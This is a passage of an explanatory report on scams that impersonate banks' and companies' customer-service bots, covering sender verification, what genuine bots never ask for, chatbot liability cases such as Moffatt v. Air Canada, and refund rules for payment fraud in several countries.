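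It is hard to say how much of the improvement the registry caused. OpenGov Asia credited it with a threefold fall in reported text scams in its first months. Scams that began with a text fell 65% from 2024 to 2025, while those that began with a call fell only 19%, according to MDDI (2026). Only texts had a registry, which fits the idea that it helped. But the registry had been compulsory since early 2023, so it can't easily explain a fall that came two years later. The ministry credits a range of new measures and tougher enforcement against people who supply SIM cards to scammers.

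Australia's SMS sender ID register took effect on 1 July 2026. Phone companies must label unregistered names "Unverified" and group their messages in a single thread, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). Shortly before the deadline, businesses had registered more than 17,000 names (ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026)). ACMA warns in *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name* that texts from a genuine business that has not registered its name will appear next to scam messages.

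India and Singapore are reserving ranges of phone numbers to help people recognise genuine calls. Indian banks had to move to numbers starting with 1600 by 1 January 2026, Business Standard (2025) reported. In August the telecoms regulator, TRAI (2026), set aside the 1601 series for service calls from utilities, couriers and logistics firms. Singapore's police began piloting a common government prefix on 2 November. A prefix is easy to explain, but it works only if phone networks stop impostors from displaying it.

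Registries don't cover messages that travel by other routes. Singapore's police describe fake courier messages sent through Apple's iMessage from email addresses and overseas numbers. GMA Network reports that scammers in the Philippines used IMSI catchers, portable devices that pose as phone masts, to send texts in brands' names. These devices send directly to nearby phones, so the phone company can't check the sender, and a fake text may appear in the same thread as a bank's real ones.

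### Verified accounts on messaging services

Some messaging services, including WhatsApp, let a business apply for verification and display a mark beside its name once approved. The mark is only as reliable as the service's check, as the verified advertisers behind the false Three helplines showed. An impostor can also write from an ordinary account and hope that nobody notices the mark is missing, or take over an account that people already trust. Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to approach the owners' contacts.

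The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Is Your Bank Actually Calling?* tells Americans that real banks never ask them to move a conversation to a private app such as WhatsApp or Signal. It describes impostors who do this to stage video calls with fake police officers. Britain's Metro Bank offers a scam-checking service on WhatsApp without contradicting this advice, because customers have to start the conversation, using a number they have saved as a contact, and the bank promises never to write first. A company that wants to use a messaging service could copy both rules and keep account matters out of the conversation.

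### What a missing badge tells the customer

Most of these methods mark genuine contacts with a badge, such as a tick, a registered name or a reserved prefix. Customers are supposed to be suspicious when the badge is missing. How suspicious they should be depends on how many genuine contacts carry one.

Suppose 80% of contacts in a bank's name are genuine, and impostors get a badge on 5% of the fakes. Of every 1,000 contacts, 800 are genuine and 200 are fake, and 190 of the fakes have no badge. If 95% of genuine contacts carry the badge, 40 don't, so a contact without a badge is genuine in 40 cases out of 230, or about 17%. If only 40% of genuine contacts carry it, 480 don't, and the share rises to 480 out of 670, or about 72%.

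| Genuine contacts with a badge | Genuine, no badge | Fake, no badge | Chance that a contact without a badge is genuine | Chance that a contact with a badge is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 99% |
| 76% | 192 | 190 | 50% | 98% |
| 40% | 480 | 190 | 72% | 97% |

Before looking for a badge, the customer should put the chance that a contact is genuine at 80%. If 40% of genuine contacts carry the badge, not finding one lowers that chance only to 72%, so a missing badge is nearly useless as a warning at that level of adoption. About three quarters of genuine contacts would need to carry the badge before a contact without one was more likely to be fake than genuine.

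A badge is reassuring at every level in the table, but only because so few fakes carry one. If 30% of fakes and 40% of genuine contacts had a badge, a contact with one would be genuine 84% of the time, barely more often than if the customer hadn't checked for a badge. That makes the generous grading by some American phone companies a serious problem.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the compulsory schemes in Singapore and Australia have an advantage over voluntary ones. In Australia, each genuine firm that stays unregistered makes the "Unverified" thread a little less alarming. A bank can't bring a whole country's calls up to 95%, but it can do that for its own calls in its own app, which makes "We aren't calling you" a strong warning.

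### Whether people notice and understand the signs

The calculation assumes that customers look for the badge and know what it means. The FCC doubts that they do, and warned that people might take a tick to mean that a call isn't a scam, when it refers only to the number. Phones add to the confusion because some show the tick while ringing, some during the call, some only in the call log afterwards and some never. The FCC expects that a verified name beside the tick would help, but doesn't present this as a tested result.

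The surveys it cites mainly measure willingness to answer. In one by TNS, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it added the reason for the call. In another, by the call-protection firm Hiya, 92% said they assume unidentified calls are fraudulent, but 56% said they sometimes answer in case the call is important. Both firms sell branded calling. Their figures suggest that people tend to answer calls that show a name, which would help an impostor who managed to display one.

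In Singapore, 84% of the public recognise the gov.sg sender, a figure that comes closer to measuring understanding. But people who recognise the real sender may still not notice when a message comes from somewhere else. How people act when the sign is missing matters most, and surveys can't measure that.

From March to August 2026, Singapore's government placed automated calls simulating a scam to 5,000 participants, mainly to teach them how such scams work. A bank could run a similar exercise, with customers who agree to it and no real accounts involved, to measure how many open the app to check whether a call is genuine. A cheaper test would ask customers to sort 20 messages into real and fake, with the usual sign of authenticity removed from some of them. If customers sort the messages no better with the sign than without it, they aren't using it.

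### When genuine messages look like scams

Customers also learn from what their banks send them. In *Avoid the Fake*, a study for the research firm Javelin, Pitt (2025) argues that banks must send consistent messages to stop impersonation. Nawrocki reports Javelin's finding that banks' genuine messages increasingly resemble scams. Some ask customers to type in their account number before anything else, and others ask them to ring the bank and read out a one-time code.

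Banks text links to customers to make reporting fraud easy, since tapping a link takes less effort than waiting for an agent. Nawrocki's article gives examples but no count, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Even a few such messages can do damage when customers check them as banks recommend. Pitt describes a customer who receives a suspicious text and, as advised, rings her bank, which confirms that the text is real. She now knows that a message that looks like a scam can be genuine, so she may trust the next one, which may well be fake. Other customers may ignore real alerts.

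Pitt proposes that a fraud alert by text or email give the details of the transaction, ask for nothing, contain no link, and direct the customer to a number she already has or to her usual login. Some customers will respond more slowly, and a fraudulent payment may go through in the meantime. A bank can reduce this risk by holding the payment until the customer confirms it in the app.

### What to check in each channel

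A customer-service bot may reach people through several channels, and each needs its own check.

| How the contact happens | What the customer should do | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in the company's app | Continue, if she opened an app she already had | Chat behind the login |
| Chat on a website | Ask general questions only, and open the app for anything about her account | A simple way to move the chat into the app |
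| Call from a person or a voice bot | Check the call status in the app, or hang up and dial the number on her card | A status for every outgoing call, and records that staff can search |
| Text or email | Treat it as news, and open the app or dial the number on her card | Alerts without links or requests |
| Message on WhatsApp or a similar service | Continue only if she started the conversation from a contact listed in the app | One listed account that never writes first |
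| Call the customer makes | Use the number on her card or statement, or in the app | The same number everywhere, and a short wait |

If a check fails or she can't complete it, she should stop and start again from the app or the card. The procedure deliberately leaves out the tick, the logo and the displayed number, which may help her decide whether to answer but shouldn't persuade her to hand over anything.

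Passing the check isn't enough either, because an attacker may have compromised the real bot. The last safeguard is the request itself.

### What a genuine bot should never ask for

A bank could publish this list in its app and on its website. A genuine bot, or a member of staff, will never ask a customer to:

- give a password, PIN or card security code;
- type a one-time code into a chat or read it out on a call;
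- move money to keep it safe, or turn it into gold or cryptocurrency;
- install software or share a screen;
- ignore a warning in the banking app;
- approve something in the app that the customer didn't start;
- switch to another messaging service, or stay on the line instead of checking.

The FCC supports the item on moving money without qualification, saying that a bank never calls or texts to ask for that. Other items depend on how the company works. In *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023), Monzo promised that its callers would never ask customers to accept a notification on their phone, while Barclays uses an app notification to prove that a call is real. Each policy can work for its own bank, but someone with accounts at both has to remember opposite rules.

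A published list does harm if the company breaks it, because a single genuine exception lets an impostor tell Ruth that her case is an exception too. Before publishing, someone should collect every text template, call script and bot instruction, including those that contractors use, and compare them with the list. Ordinary software can also block any bot reply that requests a password or code, since a language model may generate a request that nobody wrote.

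## Who answers for the bot's mistakes and the customer's losses

Even if a bank keeps every promise on that list, its bot can misquote a refund rule, its supplier can leak chat records, or an impostor can copy its name. A company is usually responsible for what its own bot tells customers, much as it is for the rest of its website. After a breach, the company has to notify people and may owe a fine, but the victims often get little compensation. Who bears the loss from an impostor's scam depends mostly on the country and on whether the customer or the criminal sent the money.

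### When the real bot gives a wrong answer

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site explained the airline's bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. It told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

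The bot was wrong, and its reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights there and back for C$1,640.36, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

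1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading, which the airline's own web page showed.
3. The airline was negligent. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
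5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though news coverage often attributes the argument to the airline.

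The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages look C$20 too low by Rivers's own method, which should have given Moffatt C$670.88. Rivers added the two ticket prices up to C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and made another C$10 error in calculating what the outbound flight should have cost.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a fairly weak precedent. Steve Hedley, a law scholar, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis when he circulated it to colleagues (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small claims courts. The lawyer Barry Sookman saw the decision as a modest step from older law on pre-programmed tools (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).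 Air Canada also put up a thin defence, relying on its contract terms without producing them and giving no information about how its bot worked. A company that shows its terms to the court might do better.

The requirement of reasonable reliance will probably decide many later disputes. A 90-day deadline is believable, but a customer who talks a bot into promising free flights for life can hardly say that she reasonably relied on it. Rivers's objection to making customers double-check suggests that a general notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" would do little to defeat a claim of reliance when the bot answers the kind of question it is there for.

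The closest later rulings come from Germany. In February 2024 a regional court in Kiel held a business-information website liable after its automated software wrongly reported that a firm faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. In September 2025 a regional court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI, an AI company, from spreading a false claim its chatbot had made about a campaign group's funding. Neither court accepted automation as an excuse, though the plaintiffs were the subjects of the statements, not customers who had relied on them.

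The money at stake in one such case is trivial for a company. In *Oh Air Canada*, Gans thought the award was far too low for the trouble the airline caused. If 1,000 customers lose C$650 each to the same wrong answer and five of them sue, the company pays about C$3,000 for an error that cost its customers C$650,000. A company that finds such an error could treat its customers more fairly, without much difficulty, by searching its chat logs for everyone who got the same answer and paying them without waiting for a claim.

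### What financial regulators expect of banks' bots

Regulators can act on errors that are too small for anyone to sue over. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household finance, published a report on banks' chatbots, *Chatbots in consumer finance*. It draws on complaints from the public, many from people stuck in "doom loops" of useless replies. One customer wrote that the bank's chat service had repeatedly promised to open a dispute, but none ever appeared. The CFPB warned that chatbots must comply with federal consumer finance law and that firms may be liable if their chatbots break it.

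A bot may fail to detect that a customer is exercising a legal right. Under Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments, a bank that learns of an unauthorised transfer must generally finish investigating within ten business days or provisionally credit the account while it keeps investigating. If a customer types "I didn't make this payment" and the bot replies with a link to a help page, the deadline may already be running without anyone at the bank knowing. Whenever a message might be a dispute, the bank should have ordinary code open a case and give the customer a reference number, even if some of these messages turn out not to be disputes.

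The CFPB's chatbot report still stands, though it has little legal force because, according to its endnotes, it imposes no obligations. It was not among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025 in a Federal Register notice (2025). But the CFPB did withdraw a 2022 circular on weak data security, which the report cites for banks' duty to protect personal information. The CFPB also announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what statute requires.

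The report's evidence is also becoming harder to get. According to Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, the agency considers these accounts one-sided. They are, but without them outsiders will find it much harder to see how banks' bots fail. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated in April 2026, reports that the CFPB has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions. However, the underlying laws are unchanged, and state attorneys general can enforce the federal consumer finance statute themselves. Banks that ignore the report are taking a risk, because a state could still use it as a checklist.

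The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers their identity, the authority customers give them, and accountability for what they do, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The plan follows the FCA-commissioned Mills Review, which Salem (2026) welcomed in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* as a shift away from a hands-off approach. Until the framework exists, a British bank must answer for its bot under the general rules on treating customers well.

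### When an attacker breaches the real bot

In the EU and the UK, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier must tell the company about a breach promptly, but the company must still notify the regulator. US states have their own laws, and Maine's gives a company up to 30 days. Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general five days after it discovered the fault in its Instagram recovery tool.

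The UK regulator fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million over the altered chat script. It could count only the last 30 days of a breach that had lasted more than four months, because the current law took effect on 25 May 2018. The fine was about 13 pence for each of the 9.4 million people Ticketmaster notified, and none of it went to them. Customers had to bring their own claims in the High Court. Ticketmaster appealed against the fine, and in 2021 a tribunal put the appeal on hold during that litigation.

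No regulator appears to have announced a penalty over Meta's recovery tool by December 2026, but a decision could easily be years away. Ticketmaster's fine came 29 months after its breach ended. Ireland's data protection regulator took six years to fine Meta €251 million over an earlier fault, in which attackers got into Facebook accounts through a profile feature in 2018.

People whose bank's bot is breached are usually better protected than people who lose an Instagram account. If the man who bought Ruth's date of birth gets her bank's real bot to change her phone number and then empties her account, in most countries the bank has to refund her because she didn't authorise the payments. No comparable rule can restore the privacy of messages that a stranger has read.

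### When an impostor uses the company's name

Payment law in most countries treats transfers the customer made differently from transfers someone else made. After an unauthorised transfer, the bank usually has to return most of the money. In authorised payment fraud, where customers are tricked into making the transfer themselves, they used to bear the loss by default because they had authorised the payment. Five jurisdictions have moved away from that default, to very different degrees.

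Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the terms. The customer's firm pays, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The customer's firm may deduct up to £100 from the refund. It can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule covers domestic bank transfers but not payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges, or to accounts the victim controls.

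**European Union.** EU law does not yet give victims of authorised fraud a general right to a refund. In November 2025 lawmakers provisionally agreed a Payment Services Regulation that would require a bank to refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as the bank to one of its customers, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks. The regulation includes a long transition period, so banks won't have to apply it before the second half of 2027. Banks in the euro area must already check the payee's name before a transfer, and may owe a refund if they fail to.

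**United States.** Regulation E covers transfers that someone else makes without the customer's authority, which the CFPB has explained includes transfers by a thief who tricked her into revealing her login. Carelessness does not increase her liability, which is at most $50 if she reports promptly. The rule does not cover money she sends herself. Zelle, the payment network owned by large US banks, has required its members to refund some impostor scams since 2023, but this is a network rule, so it can change without legislation. In May 2025 the CFPB dropped a proposal that would have extended Regulation E to newer payment systems but did not deal with scams, as the National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance and Proposed Rules on Data Broker, Video Game Payments* (2025) reports.

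Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing that leads to unauthorised transfers. The bank bears the whole loss if it neglected one of its listed duties, such as imposing a 12-hour pause on risky actions after someone activates a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company neglected its own to block scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments that customers make themselves.

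Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims get no automatic refund, but they can claim compensation from a business that failed in its duties, first through the business's complaints process and then through the national financial ombudsman. The duties apply to a sector only after the government designates it, and the government planned to phase in the designations and detailed codes during 2026 and 2027.

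### One payment of 10,000 under each set of rules

Suppose Ruth chats with a spoofed bot that warns her that criminals have got into her account. She sends 10,000 in local currency to a "safe" account in the same country and reports it the next morning. The last column covers the case where she instead types her password and code into the chat and the impostor sends the money.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Ruth sends the 10,000 | The impostor sends it |
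|---|---|---|---|
| UK | In force | £9,900 to £10,000 back, unless she was grossly careless | All but £35 at most, unless she was grossly careless |
| EU | New regulation agreed, not yet applied | No EU right now; €10,000 under the new regulation | All but €50 at most, unless she was grossly careless |
| US | Regulation E in force | No legal right; a network's own rules may help | At least $9,950 |
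| Singapore | In force | Nothing under the framework | S$10,000 if the bank or phone company failed in a duty; otherwise nothing |
| Australia | Law passed, duties being phased in | Depends on proving that a business failed in its duties | Depends on whether she gave the code away "voluntarily" under the banks' payments code |

In Britain, Ruth's bank and the receiving bank each pay up to £5,000, whether a person or a machine deceived her and whichever company the impostor claimed to represent. If the bot had posed as an airline, the two banks would pay the same and the airline would pay nothing. The scheme therefore gives an airline no financial reason to fix a helpline that nobody answers, although the queue may have sent its customers to the impostor.

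Other definitions seem to assume human impostors. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal covered a fraudster "pretending to be an employee" of the customer's bank. A bot that introduces itself as the bank's AI assistant is not obviously pretending to be an employee, so a bank could use the proposal's wording to refuse a refund. Singapore's framework covers details entered on a fake website, but not details the victim gives a scammer directly by text or phone. A fake chat window on a fake website could plausibly count as either. If Ruth read her code to a voice bot on the phone, she would probably get nothing.

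Under the American rule, Ruth gets nearly everything back if she gives a criminal her password, but may get nothing if she keeps it to herself and moves the money as the criminal instructs. An impostor who knows this could choose to have victims move the money themselves, because their banks then have less reason to stop the payment.

### Whether companies should pay

Supporters of refunds argue that the bank has better information, because it sees thousands of scam payments while Ruth may see one in her life. The receiving bank can also notice that a new account is collecting large sums from strangers.

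Liability gives banks a reason to use that information. Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments, of which 20 are scams averaging £2,500. Phoning every customer first, at £30 a call, would cost £30,000 and prevent losses of up to £50,000. Calling would therefore save money for a bank that bears all the losses, but not for one that bears half, which would save at most £25,000, or for one that bears none. Splitting the losses gives the receiving bank a reason to act but weakens the sending bank's, so the 50:50 rule depends on both being able to help prevent scams.

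Opponents reply that refunds make customers careless, raise prices for honest customers, and will lead nervous banks to block legitimate payments. They also object that the firms where scams start pay nothing. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants the media regulator Ofcom to place the toughest duties on the largest online platforms. It argues in its *Fraud report 2026 press release* (2026) that refunds alone can't stop criminals because the stolen money still reaches them.

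### Evidence from the UK scheme

Britain's experience can test some of these arguments. Frontier Economics, a consultancy commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), compared the scheme's first year with 2023. The value of authorised payment fraud over the main domestic payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

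Banks' total refund bill did not change. They saved about £39 million because there was less fraud, but paid about £39 million more because they refunded a larger share of the remaining losses. Their other costs, mostly for fraud detection, rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year.

It is harder to show that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on which firms saw the largest falls. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with extreme rates in one year tend to move back towards the average anyway, so some of this pattern would appear without any rule. But that tendency alone does not easily explain falls of more than half at all five of the firms that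 had received the most, and firms said in interviews that the rule had prompted or sped up their spending. Measured against a baseline of no change in fraud, the rule needs to have caused between 60% and 77% of the fall to cover its costs.

The PSR reports that firms refused only 3% of claims for lack of care in the refund rule's first 18 months, and it sees no sign that people have become much less cautious (PSR, 2026). The refusal rate is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception is hard to use even when they think it applies. Better evidence is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, since people who don't know about a refund are unlikely to become careless because of it. But with so few people aware of the rule, the argument that refunds make people careless has hardly been tested.

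Low awareness of the refund rule costs victims money. Around half of those who got no refund had never asked for one, according to the survey in PSR (2025). A bank could tell every customer who reports a scam about the rule, and its bot could do this as soon as the customer describes what happened.

The rule may have pushed some fraud elsewhere. Reported losses on authorised payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Estimated losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. Frontier Economics puts the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole rise in payments abroad, and unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics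 still thinks the benefit is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is reasonable but unproven.

Firms added checks mainly to payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and payments by customers who seemed vulnerable. Use of domestic transfers kept growing, but that growth doesn't show how many honest customers had a payment stopped, and the evaluation has no count of them. The missing count is probably the largest gap in the evidence against the scheme's critics.

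The share of losses refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record cases differently and some see more scams that the rule doesn't cover. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others refused none. Whether Ruth gets her £10,000 back may therefore depend on where she banks, even though the rule was meant to end such differences.

Newer figures are less encouraging. Losses to authorised payment fraud rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures come from UK Finance, which counts cases when firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months on average to report them, so some of the 2026 cases began before the rule. This delay explains less of the rise with each half-year.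 If losses are still rising at this rate in the 2027 figures, it will be hard to argue that the rule reduced fraud for long.

The rules are likely to change again. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. It covers clearer guidance on when a customer has been too careless, and yearly data on the platforms and services that fraudsters use to reach victims. If that data included whether the victim had dealt with a chat window or an automated voice, Britain would have its first official count of scams by spoofed bots.
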